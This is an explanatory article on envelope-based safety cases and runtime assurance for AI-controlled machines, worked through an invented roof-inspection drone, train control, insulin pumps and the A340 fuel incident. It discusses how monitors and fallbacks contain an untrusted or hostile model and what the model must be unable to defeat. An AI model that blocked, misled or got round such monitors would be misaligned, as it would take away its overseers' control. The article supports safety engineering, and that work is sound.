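# Safety cases built on an envelope argument: showing that an AI system stays within bounds even when its model misbehaves

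## What an envelope argument claims and why it is used

An envelope argument is a way of showing that a machine under the control of an AI model is safe enough to use, without first showing that the model behaves well. Take a drone that inspects the roofs of an industrial site. A learned policy flies it: a neural network that turns camera images and position readings into steering commands. A public road runs along the edge of the site, and the drone must never cross the boundary between the two. A second program, a few hundred lines of ordinary code, runs beside the network. It reads the drone's position and speed and works out whether the drone could still stop before the boundary. When the margin is nearly gone, it cuts off the network's commands and brakes the drone to a hover. The envelope argument for this drone rests on the small program. The network may be excellent or hopeless; as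 long as the program works, along with the sensors and motors it needs, the drone stays on the site. (The drone is an invented example, and all its figures are illustrative.)

An envelope argument is one form of safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which takes its wording from a defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A case for a drone over a fenced site in daylight therefore does not carry over to the same drone above a city street. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a run of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Industry concluded from these disasters that operators should have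 to argue explicitly that a system is safe.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the drone can stop within 15 metres from its top speed". Evidence is whatever bears on the truth of a claim, such as records of braking trials in strong wind, a proof about the code or an inspection report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the detailed claims, and from those to the top claim that the system is acceptably safe.

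The reasoning starts from hazards, conditions that can lead to harm. A drone above the road is a hazard because it could crash into a car. From each hazard, engineers derive a safety property, a condition that must hold at all times because breaking it can cause harm. In this case, the drone must stay on the site's side of the boundary. A performance property is something the system should do well but can fail at without danger, such as photographing the whole roof. If the drone runs low on battery halfway through and lands at its base, the operator only loses time.

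The envelope is the set of states, or of commands, within which the safety properties hold. For the drone, it includes every position inside the boundary, but the small program cannot safely allow all of them. A drone flying at full speed towards the boundary from one metre away is still inside the envelope, yet nothing can stop it in time. The program therefore works with a smaller region, the recoverable set, which contains the states from which it can still keep the drone inside. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile-phone networks, describes confusing the two sets as a common error in practice.

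A monitor watches for the edge of the recoverable set. When it intervenes, a simple behaviour called the fallback takes over, which for the drone means braking to a hover. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, in which a switch passes control from an untrusted controller to a simple, trusted one.

Credit, another important term in judging such a case, is the amount of trust in a component that the safety case relies on to reach its conclusion. The case gives the brakes a great deal of credit, but it gives the drone's network none for staying inside the boundary, because no step in the reasoning assumes the network will behave well.

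### Why nobody simply tests the model

The obvious alternative, flying the network for a long time and counting its failures, can work for modest targets but not for those regulators set for the worst accidents. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of systems in large aircraft, a failure that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. This limit looks less extreme when applied to a whole fleet. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about one in ten for 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life, and the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on board.

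In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby convert the target into testing time. One unit would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, and a thousand units running day and night would still need more than a century. The report also gives a rule of thumb that n hours without a failure support roughly even odds of another n hours without one.

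The rule goes back to Littlewood and Strigini, and the derivation is short. Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of getting through a further t hours is e^(−λt). An observer starts with no opinion about λ and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. Low rates fit that record better than high ones, so the observer gives them more weight. Averaging the chance of survival over the weighted rates gives

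P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

which equals one half when t = t₀.

Suppose the drone's network has flown 2,000 test hours without once heading over the boundary, and the operator now plans a fleet of 100 drones, each flying 500 hours a year. The fleet will fly 50,000 hours in its first year. With no monitor, the formula gives a chance of 2,000 / 52,000, or about 4 per cent, that the year will pass without a crossing. An observer with good reasons beyond the test flights to trust the network would arrive at a higher figure.

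Even this calculation is optimistic, because it holds only if the test flights resemble later flights. A network tested only in summer has no record of flying over snow-covered roofs. The calculation also holds only if the network stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long stretch of failure-free running. Retraining a network changes far more than a typical repair does, and developers retrain often. For cars, *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) cites estimates that demonstrating acceptable safety would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of test miles.

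People come to trust conventional software in critical roles largely by drawing on knowledge from outside the tests. In the general version of the formula, two numbers, a and b, represent the observer's earlier beliefs, and the chance of surviving a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a. Littlewood and Strigini work through a case in which the observer wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. To reach that level of confidence, the observer must in effect have believed in the million hours before testing began. Engineers who know exactly how a program works can sometimes justify a strong prior belief, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that they could often justify one strong enough.

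Much less outside knowledge is available for a neural network. Jha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still change a classifier's answer. They take these as a sign that an image classified correctly may differ by only a few pixels from one classified wrongly, so good performance on the test images is weak evidence of good performance on nearly identical ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude more generally that critical components require a near-complete understanding of their behaviour, which nobody can provide for components of this kind.

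### Guarding the model or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two strategies for dealing with this. In the first, which they call dependability, engineers treat the model as an untrusted box and surround it with guards that they can assure by conventional means. In the second, trustworthiness, engineers try to build confidence in the model itself from its training data, its test results and whatever else they can learn about how it works.

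An envelope argument is attractive for dependability because the hardest assurance work falls on the simplest parts of the system. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an unmanned aircraft with a geofence, a programmed boundary much like the drone's. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the effect as a separation of capability from authority, in which the model proposes actions and runtime checks determine whether they reach the motors. The approach is also commercially attractive. If the safety case attaches to the gate through which the model's commands must pass, the developer can retrain or replace the model without redoing the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) aim to make this claim precise in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*.

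The strategy also fits long-standing aviation practice. Under the FAA guidance, applicants should assume that any single element may fail during any one flight, however unlikely the failure, and design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. Engineers follow the same rule when they treat the network as another element that will eventually fail.

Even a small monitor cannot be shown to meet a very demanding target through test hours, any more than the network can, so its support has to come mostly from analysis and proof. Littlewood and Strigini's reservation about proofs still applies. A proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. For example, a flawless proof that the drone stops before the programmed line is of little use if a surveyor put the line in the wrong place.

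Trustworthiness is the broader of the two strategies, and regulators are putting considerable effort into it. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), describes a framework under which applicants show that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely within a declared domain. The evidence includes robustness testing, controls on data collection and labelling, and monitoring after the system enters service. This work can address failures that keeping a system inside a boundary cannot prevent. If a drone's network classifies a photograph of a cracked roof beam as sound, someone may get hurt even though the drone never left its boundary. A better network also improves performance, because the monitor has to intervene less often.

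Bloomfield and Rushby take a much harder line in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and want engineers to work on "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". Their case is strong where a few measurable quantities, such as position and speed, capture the hazard, because the guard is much easier to understand than the model and the fallback is obvious. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that writes software or sends messages on a user's behalf. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves grant that correctness is hard to specify or check there, and that the external check for systems built around a language model will probably involve more AI. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that such systems usually lack a certified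 region of operation and a verified fallback with exact conditions for switching to it. Until someone supplies those, the developer of an assistant has little choice but to learn as much as possible about the model.

Many systems mix the two strategies, and Bloomfield and Rushby present them as the ends of a spectrum. The drone would need a mix if it also had to keep clear of people working on the roofs. The small program can read the drone's position from a satellite receiver, but the only component able to locate a roofer may be another neural network that processes camera images. More generally, Jha and colleagues argue that conventional software can usually check whether an action is safe given a description of the surroundings, so the accuracy of that description becomes the central concern. A safety case for the extended drone would not rely on the flying network, but it would rely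 heavily on the person-detecting network, which would need trustworthiness evidence of the kind EASA describes.

Credit is therefore a better guide to a safety case than its strategy's label, because credit shows which components need strong evidence. EASA similarly ties the amount of assurance work to the risk and to the degree of reliance on the AI. Under its approach, an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if all its outputs are fully and independently verified.

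### The argument in five claims

For the hazard that the boundary does cover, the drone's whole safety case comes down to five claims.

1. The limits are the right ones. The programmed boundary lies where the danger begins, and no hazard within the scope of the case lacks a limit.
2. Staying within the limits prevents the harm. A drone that never crosses the line cannot injure anyone on the road, even if it loses power beside the fence.
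3. The monitor acts in time. It intervenes while the drone can still stop, allowing for wind and for delay in its own readings.
4. The fallback works from wherever the monitor engages it, including at top speed and with a weak battery.
5. The model cannot defeat any of this. No command or sequence of commands from the network can block the monitor, mislead it or take away the drone's ability to brake.

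The conclusion needs all five claims, so strong evidence for four does not make up for a gap in the evidence for the other. Wan and colleagues give a mathematical counterpart to the last three. They prove an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation that is the same for any model behind the gate, even if an adversary substitutes a hostile one partway through a run. The proof requires the gate to maintain a set of permitted actions that excludes any action that would break the safety rule or make the fallback unavailable, apart from a small probability of error that is included in the bound. The fallback must also be certified at the design stage, and the model must have no other route to the actuators. The proof takes the safety rule as given, and support for the first two claims has to come from people who know the site and the road beside it.

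## Separating safety properties from performance properties

Engineers choose the limits for an envelope argument before they write the monitor. They list the ways the system could hurt someone and, for each hazard, write a condition that must always hold. Then they check whether a monitor and a fallback could enforce that condition. Usually there are some conditions that no monitor can enforce, and the safety case has to support those in another way.

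### From hazards to enforceable conditions

A hazard analysis identifies the safety properties. One common method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to avoid, such as deaths or property damage. Analysts work back from each loss to the hazards that could cause it, and from each hazard to the control actions that could create it. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) uses STPA to design monitors and derives the safety constraints for the whole system from its hazards. For the inspection drone, one loss is a death on the road, and an unsafe control action that could lead to it is a command to keep flying forward near the boundary.

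No method guarantees a complete list of hazards. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in template safety arguments written for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate and want analysts to show that they used all reasonable means to achieve it. Analysts often miss hazards because they look at too small a system. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards in its social setting. Analysts who looked only at the drone might overlook the possibility that a motorist brakes hard on seeing it hover beside the fence.

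Whether a condition counts as a safety property depends on how the system is used. Arriving on time is a performance property for a drone that photographs roofs, but a safety property for one that carries blood to an operating theatre, because a late delivery could kill a patient.

Each condition on the list then faces three questions:

1. Can the monitor measure it during operation?
2. Can the monitor foresee a breach early enough to prevent it?
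3. Is there a safe state that the fallback can reach and hold for as long as necessary?

Measuring the condition is difficult because it concerns the world, and the monitor has only its readings. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines one set of variables for the system and another for what the monitor observes, and explains that a monitor that cannot observe the system's path cannot compute the risk directly. A satellite receiver gives the drone's position to within a few metres, and engineers can allow for the error, but a simple program has no comparable measurement for whether a shape on a roof is a person or a chimney.

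Foreseeing a breach in time comes down to an inequality:

time from warning to breach > time for the monitor to react + time for the fallback to take effect

A drone that brakes in three seconds needs only a few seconds of warning, while a treatment that takes an hour to work needs more than an hour. Some failures, such as a motor seizing in flight, may give no warning.

The safe state has to be safe in the system's actual surroundings, and it must not depend on the model. It also has to leave the system some use. An envelope that kept the drone on the ground would be safe, but the drone couldn't do its job. Bloomfield and colleagues ask whether engineers can identify a region that is both safe and effective, and whether they can describe it in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component itself.

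The envelope can include only conditions that pass all three tests. Engineers can sometimes replace a condition that fails with a stricter one that passes. The drone's simple program cannot detect a roofer, but it can measure height, so a rule to stay ten metres above the highest roof would keep a working drone clear of anyone standing on a roof. The photographs would be worse, however. If the inspection needs close-ups, the operator cannot use this rule, and the original hazard goes back on the list.

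### Trains, insulin, cars and diagnosis

Railways come close to the ideal case. In the United States, positive train control is an automatic system that slows or stops a train when its operator fails to. The Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC System Information* lists four events the system must prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into an established work zone, and movement through a main-line switch in the wrong position. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2020) likewise states that a system must "reliably and functionally prevent" these events. All four are hazards of the whole railway, and each translates into a speed the train must not exceed or a point it must not pass.

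These limits pass the three tests. Equipment on the train can measure speed and position, braking distance follows from known physics, and a stationary train is usually safe, though not in every place. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a failed train that comes to a halt. The system was also designed from the start not to rely fully on the driver. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026), it guards against crew errors from causes such as distraction and fatigue, and by 2020 it covered 57,536 route-miles. The calculation does not depend on why the driver fails, so the same limits would hold for a neural network at the controls, provided that the network could not interfere with the brakes or the position data. The driver remains responsible for punctuality, a smooth ride, and responding to people who step onto the open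 track, a hazard that none of the four requirements covers.

Automated insulin delivery is a harder case because a dose can be harmful if it is too large or too small. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, so an automated system reads a glucose sensor, calculates a dose and commands a pump. Too much insulin drives blood glucose dangerously low, and too little lets it climb, which over many hours can also become an emergency. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2023) draws requirements for such a controller from the diabetes literature. One requires the controller to stop dosing once the pump has delivered a maximum amount. Another requires it to suspend dosing when the actual or predicted glucose reading falls below a threshold.

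The maximum dose suits an envelope well because the pump can count what it has delivered and refuse the next dose before any harm occurs, and the patient can safely go without more insulin for a while. Suspending delivery at low glucose protects less well because insulin already in the body keeps working after the pump stops. That is a reason to act on predicted readings, but the protection then depends on a learned predictor, whereas a rule based on actual readings does not.

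Neither rule prevents under-dosing. A controller that delivered nothing all night would never exceed the maximum dose. Bagheri and colleagues have separate requirements for under-dosing, including that glucose should not stay above a high threshold for more than a set number of minutes. A monitor can check this with the same sensor and sound an alarm, but correcting the problem is harder. The monitor can enforce a maximum by refusing an action, whereas correcting under-dosing requires delivering more insulin, in an amount that depends on meals, exercise and the patient's sensitivity to insulin. Too much causes the low glucose that the maximum was meant to prevent. The monitor also can't rely on a fixed pump setting as a fallback, because no setting is safe indefinitely for a patient who may eat a large meal or go for a run.

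Regulators' documents show the same asymmetry. *Product Classification*, from the US medical regulator, the FDA, has a separate category for controllers that only suspend and resume insulin. The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump with a fuller controller, switches to a limited mode when it has had no glucose readings for 20 minutes. In that mode, according to FDA material republished by the firm Innolitics, the user receives "no more than preprogrammed basal insulin", the steady background supply. This also sets only a maximum dose, and a user who has just eaten may need more. The FDA's clearance letter (2025) describes a manual mode with the algorithm switched off. Much of the protection against under-dosing has to come from the dosing algorithm, or from a person who notices the alarm and acts.

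A self-driving car also has limits, such as a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. But its monitor must first recognise what is around the car, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect that to require learned perception.

In medical diagnosis, an envelope can enforce almost none of what safety requires. Suppose a model reads chest scans and reports each as clear or suspicious. The hazard is that a patient with a tumour receives a clear report and goes untreated. Preventing this requires a correct report, and no monitor can check correctness without knowing whether the tumour is there, which is what the hospital wanted the model to find out. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that tolerating faults depends on requirements defined well enough for someone to recognise an error. Limits on the output do not help either, since "clear" is a normal report. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a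 similar weakness in monitors for learned sensors, which can miss an erroneous output if it stays within the permitted region.

A hospital has a safe state, which is to send the scan to a radiologist, but the monitor cannot identify which scans to send. Flagging disagreements with a second, independently built model might catch many errors, but both models can miss the same faint shadow. If the hospital sends every scan to the radiologist, the radiologist's reading becomes the main support for the safety case. That may be a sensible way to use the model, although it loses most of the labour savings the model was meant to provide.

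### Why limits should come from the whole system

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case for the whole system, rather than from component specifications. Component specifications already exist and are precise, so engineers can turn them into checks with little extra work. But Littlewood and Rushby argue that critical software generally meets its specification, because the industry's methods are good at ensuring that. The faults that remain are often in the specification itself, or arise between components that each work as intended, and a monitor that checks the software against its specification would miss them.

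Their example is an Airbus A340, registration G-VATL, that had a fuel emergency on 8 February 2005 while flying from Hong Kong to London. It carried 293 passengers and 18 crew, according to a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005). Each of the four engines drew fuel from its own inner wing tank. Two fuel control computers, one as master and the other as standby, kept those tanks topped up from the centre, tail and outer wing tanks.

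According to the AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the master computer lost its ability to command the pumps and valves at about 19:34, some three hours after take-off, and probably lost its ability to send warnings too. The standby computer did not take over. At 19:41 the tank for the No 1 engine fell below 17,200 kg, the level at which fuel should have begun to arrive from the centre tank, but none did. The tank reached 1,000 kg at 02:58, which should have set off the normal low-level warning. The engine ran down at about 03:30. Minutes later the No 4 engine began to lose power, and recovered only when the pilots opened the valves that let engines share fuel. They landed safely at Amsterdam with almost 23 tonnes of fuel on board.

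A unit independent of the two control computers was monitoring the fuel level in the inner tanks. Its alarm would have triggered at between 704 and 840 kg, roughly 21 to 25 minutes before the tank emptied at the rate it was draining. The alarm never reached the pilots, because the flight warning computer ignored this unit unless both control computers had failed, and at least one still appeared to be working. Littlewood and Rushby found no stated reason for this logic. They suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working control computer has more sensor data and can estimate the fuel level more accurately.

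Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which began to go wrong at 19:41, nearly eight hours before the engine ran down. The total amount of fuel never looked wrong, because none had leaked. The pilots called up the fuel page six times between the failure and the emergency without noticing the problem, and the AAIB points out that nobody required them to check the distribution.

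The extra hours probably weren't necessary on this flight, since the AAIB concluded that the crew would have moved the fuel by hand if they had received even the late alarm. It recommended that the backup alarm should always sound. Monitoring distribution has a more general advantage, which is that a bad distribution of fuel seems unlikely to trigger false alarms, so designers would have had less reason to suppress the warning.

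Monitoring the right property is not enough. The A340 already had a warning for failed transfers between tanks, due at 19:41, but only the control computers could send it, so a distribution monitor would have needed its own route to the cockpit. The accident is also a less pure example of faulty requirements than Littlewood and Rushby's account suggests. The AAIB found a programming error that disabled a check inside the control computers. That check should have handed control to the standby when the low-level warning failed to go out. Still, the flight warning computer followed its logic exactly and would have passed a check against its specification.

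In a smaller example, one line in the table of insulin requirements that Bagheri and colleagues compiled requires the controller to infuse additional insulin while glucose is below its target. Insulin lowers glucose, so this is presumably a wording error. An engineer who started from the hazard of low glucose would notice it at once, but monitors generated automatically from the table would enforce it.

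### Hazards that the envelope leaves out

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, discuss designs in which a complex "doer" acts and a simple "checker" stops it when necessary. They argue that if the checker covers only some of the safety properties, the design implicitly relies on the doer for the rest, which makes the doer safety-relevant. Its developers therefore cannot call it "not safety-related" just because the checker handles some hazards.

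If a safety case relies on the model to handle a hazard outside the envelope, developers cannot retrain the model without revisiting the case, because evidence about the old version may not hold for the new one.

Analysts must state in the case what supports safety against each remaining hazard. Where they can find no feasible control, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest fundamentally redesigning the system, reassessing whether the risk is tolerable, or limiting how people use the system. The alternative is to state openly that safety depends on the model and provide evidence that the model is good enough. Bagheri and colleagues do this for insulin dosing. They claim that the dosing part is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and argue separately that the learned predictor is good enough. Their evidence includes an analysis of the training data and formal checks that the network's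 predictions are consistent with basic facts about the body, such as that insulin lowers glucose. These checks can expose a badly wrong network, but a network that gets the direction right can still be too inaccurate for a patient who forgot to enter a meal. The case therefore also needs a bound on the size of the prediction error.

Applying the tests to some of the drone's hazards gives the following result. The details are illustrative, like the drone itself.

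| Hazard | Can the monitor measure it? | Can it foresee a breach in time? | Is there a safe state? | Support in the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flies over the road | Yes, from position and speed | Yes, from braking distance | Yes, a hover inside the site | Envelope |
| Battery runs out in the air | Yes, from charge and power use | Yes, from the time needed to land | Yes, on a landing pad | Envelope |
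| Motor fails above a worker | Only once it has happened | No | No | Closed area below the flight path |
| Drone hits a roofer | Only with a learned detector | Only if the detector is quick enough | Yes, a hover at a distance | Closed roofs, and evidence for the detector |
| Drone's network misses a cracked beam | No | No | Only if an engineer inspects every roof | Engineers' own inspections |

### The drone's claim tree

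A claim tree shows the top claim of a safety case and the smaller claims that support it. Here is the drone's tree in plain sentences.

The top claim is that the drone is acceptably safe for photographing roofs on this site, in daylight and in winds of up to 10 metres per second.

1. The hazard list is adequate for this site. Site staff, drone engineers and a road-safety specialist carried out the analysis and compared it with accident reports from similar sites.
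2. The drone does not injure anyone on the road.
   - The programmed line lies far enough inside the fence that a drone which loses power there lands on the site, and far enough from the road that it does not startle drivers.
   - The monitor engages the brakes while the drone can still stop before the line.
   - Braking to a hover works at every speed, wind strength and battery level at which the monitor may engage it.
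   - No command from the flying network can block the monitor, change its readings or disable the brakes.
3. The drone does not fall because of an empty battery.
   - The monitor always keeps enough charge in reserve to reach a landing pad, including after a period of hovering.
   - A conventional landing program takes the drone there, and the flying network cannot override it.
4. The drone does not injure anyone working on the site.
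   - The site manager closes the roofs and the ground below the flight path, and checks that they are empty before take-off.
   - If someone climbs onto a roof anyway, the person-detecting network finds them early enough for the monitor to stop the drone at a safe distance. Trials on these roofs, with people in ordinary work clothes, support this claim.
   - The developer repeats the trials whenever it retrains the person-detecting network.
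5. Nobody comes to harm because the drone's network missed a defect.
   - A structural engineer inspects every roof on the normal schedule, whatever the network reports.
   - The owner uses the network's reports only to bring inspections forward, never to postpone or cancel them.

No claim in this tree relies on the flying network, so its developer can retrain it freely as long as the claims still hold. Claim 4 relies partly on the person-detecting network and partly on the site manager. Photographing the whole roof is a performance property, so it does not appear in the tree.

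Claim 5 is the easiest to lose after approval. If the network's reports prove reliable for two years, the owner may start skipping inspections of roofs that the network has marked as sound. The drone would be unchanged, but a safety claim would now depend on the network, and nobody would have gathered evidence for that claim.

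## Computing the limits and the point at which the monitor must act

One claim in the drone's tree is that the monitor engages the brakes while the drone can still stop before the line. To support it, engineers have to calculate how close to the line the drone can get before it must brake. Wan and colleagues take this distance as given in their proof. For a drone flying straight at a boundary, the calculation needs only school physics.

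### Why the monitor acts before the boundary

Suppose the drone is 20 metres from the line, flying towards it at 15 m/s, and its brakes can take 5 m/s off its speed every second. It is still inside the envelope, but stopping from speed v with braking b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which here is 22.5 metres. Even if the drone brakes fully now, it will cross the line at 5 m/s. If the monitor waited until the drone reached the line, the drone would stop 22.5 metres past it.

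The recoverable set leaves such states out. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) requires every later state under the fallback to be safe as well. This makes the set invariant under the fallback, meaning that a system that starts inside the set stays inside for as long as the fallback runs. For example, a drone that is braking and has room to stop still has room to stop a moment later, and once it hovers it stays where it is.

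Invariance lets engineers reason one step at a time instead of predicting the network's behaviour over a whole flight. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the drone would still be in the recoverable set if the network kept control a little longer and gave the worst possible commands. If so, the network keeps control; otherwise, the fallback takes over while the drone is still in the set. A drone that takes off inside the set therefore never leaves it.

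Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the existence, size and shape of a recoverable set all depend on the fallback controller. The largest set that any controller could achieve is the viability kernel, and a simple fallback may protect only part of it. If engineers replace hard braking with gentler braking to spare the motors, they have to recalculate the set.

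The term "safe set" can mislead because papers define it differently. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the whole region the drone may occupy, which is the envelope. Hobbs and colleagues use it for the smaller invariant region inside the envelope. An engineer who took a limit from one document and a definition from the other could set the monitor to act too late.

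### The drone's switching distance

The monitor cannot wait for the exact edge of the recoverable set either, because it takes time to act. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the set by the most that the state can change in one time step. For the drone, the worst change comes from a network that accelerates towards the road until the monitor cuts it off. The calculation uses the speed v and four constants, all with illustrative values:

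- a = 3 m/s² is the greatest acceleration towards the line that the drone can reach.
- T = 0.2 s is the total delay from a sensor reading to the start of braking. It includes the age of the reading, the wait for the next check, the computation and the response of the motors.
- b = 5 m/s² is the braking that the drone can guarantee.
- e = 2 m is the largest error in the measured distance to the line.

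At 15 m/s, the drone covers vT = 3 metres during the delay, plus aT²/2 = 0.06 metres because it is accelerating. Its speed rises to v + aT = 15.6 m/s. It then brakes to a stop in (v + aT)/b = 3.12 seconds. Its average speed while braking is half the speed at which braking began, so it covers (v + aT)²/(2b) = 24.3 metres. Finally, the drone may be up to 2 metres closer to the line than its reading indicates. The switching distance is the sum:

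d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) + e ≈ 29.4 m

The network may keep control only while the measured distance is greater than d.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved the same condition, without e, for wheeled robots and stationary obstacles. They write it in another form:

v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)

This form separates the edge of the recoverable set, 22.5 metres, from the 4.9 metres that the delay adds. Every metre the drone travels during the delay adds 1.6 metres to the total, because the speed it gains also lengthens the braking distance.

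If the drone had to detect the hazard with a sensor instead of reading a line from a map, the sensor would need a range of at least this distance, as *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) observes. For a moving hazard, such as the car ahead on a road, the calculation also needs terms for the hazard's motion.

### Every constant is a claim

Suppose the real braking is 4 m/s² and everything else is as assumed. The drone needs 35.5 metres, but the monitor still switches at 29.4. With the worst position error, the drone crosses the line at about 7 m/s and stops roughly 6 metres beyond it. Even with a perfect position reading, it would overshoot by about 4 metres.

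The monitor and the fallback both worked as designed: the monitor switched at the programmed distance, and the fallback braked as hard as the drone could. Software tests would not reveal the problem, because the code correctly evaluates a formula that contains a wrong number. The engineers might have measured braking of 5 m/s² on a calm day with a fresh battery, while the real flight had a cold battery and a wind blowing towards the road.

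Mitsch and colleagues cover this case with a version of their condition that multiplies the braking by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.8 reduces it from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s² and gives the longer distance. The proof is valid for either value, so it doesn't show which one is true of the drone. Each constant is a factual claim about the machine or its surroundings and needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Possible true value | Distance needed | Evidence for the assumption |
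|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of at least 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 35.5 m | Braking trials with the weakest permitted battery, the heaviest load and the strongest permitted tailwind |
| Total delay of at most 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 37.1 m | Worst-case timing analysis, and measurements from sensor to motor |
| Acceleration of at most 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 31.4 m | Motor limits, and trials with full power and a tailwind |
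| Position error of at most 2 m | 4 m | 31.4 m | Survey of the line, and receiver tests beside tall buildings |
| Exact speed reading | 0.5 m/s too low | 31.1 m | Comparison with an independent speed measurement |

Errors in several constants add up, and some make each other worse. With both braking of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the drone needs 43.9 metres. The 14.5-metre shortfall is larger than the two separate shortfalls combined, because the drone gains more speed during the longer delay and then sheds it more slowly.

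The evidence has to support the worst value within the conditions that the safety case covers, not the average. The acceleration figure also has to come from the physical limits of the drone, or from a limiter that the network cannot change. If the drone's engineers had obtained 3 m/s² by watching the network fly, the calculation would depend on how that network behaved, and a retrained network might accelerate harder. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, computes its switching regions from every command the untrusted controller could issue. It makes no assumption about the controller's code, but its safety theorem holds only if the set of commands it assumes includes every command the controller actually issues.

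Engineers could protect themselves by assuming very pessimistic values throughout, but this would make the system much less useful. Assuming braking of only 2.5 m/s², for example, would increase the switching distance to 53.7 metres, which could rule out most of the roofs on a small site.

### Limits for more complicated motion

The formula is short because a straight approach takes only two numbers to describe, distance and speed. A real drone has to tilt before it can brake, and it may also be turning or climbing. Singletary and colleagues describe their drone with 13 numbers for its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Engineers have three main ways of finding limits for such systems.

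**Reachability analysis** works out which states a system can get to. In the Hamilton–Jacobi version, each state x receives a score:

V(x) = the greatest achievable value, over all possible controls, of the smallest distance to danger from now on

The distance counts as negative once the system is in the unsafe region. A drone 20 metres from the line at 15 m/s scores −2.5, because the best it can do is stop 2.5 metres past the line. At 30 metres and the same speed, it scores 7.5. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the states that score zero or more form the largest possible recoverable set. The calculation also gives a fallback, which always chooses the control that raises the score fastest.

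Computers usually find the scores on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Their example, a small car on a track, has five variables and a grid of about 159 million points. A grid with only 20 values for each of the racing drone's 13 variables would have about 8 × 10¹⁶ points.

The exact solution proves that, from every state in the set, some control keeps the system safe indefinitely. A computed solution approaches the exact one as the grid becomes finer. The result assumes that the equations of motion and the limits on the controls are right, and the basic version leaves out wind. A robust version assumes the worst gust within a stated bound at every moment, so its guarantee covers only gusts up to that bound.

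Other forms of reachability analysis compute how a set of states evolves over time under a fixed controller. Some scale much better, but they overestimate where the system can go, and the overestimate can grow with the length of the forecast. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) keeps the forecast short and computes it while a vehicle is driving. The safety controller takes over if the states the vehicle could reach overlap with an obstacle or with the states another vehicle could reach.

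**A control barrier function** is a formula h that is zero or more inside the recoverable set and negative outside it. The monitor limits how fast h may fall. In a simple version, with a positive constant k, the rule is:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

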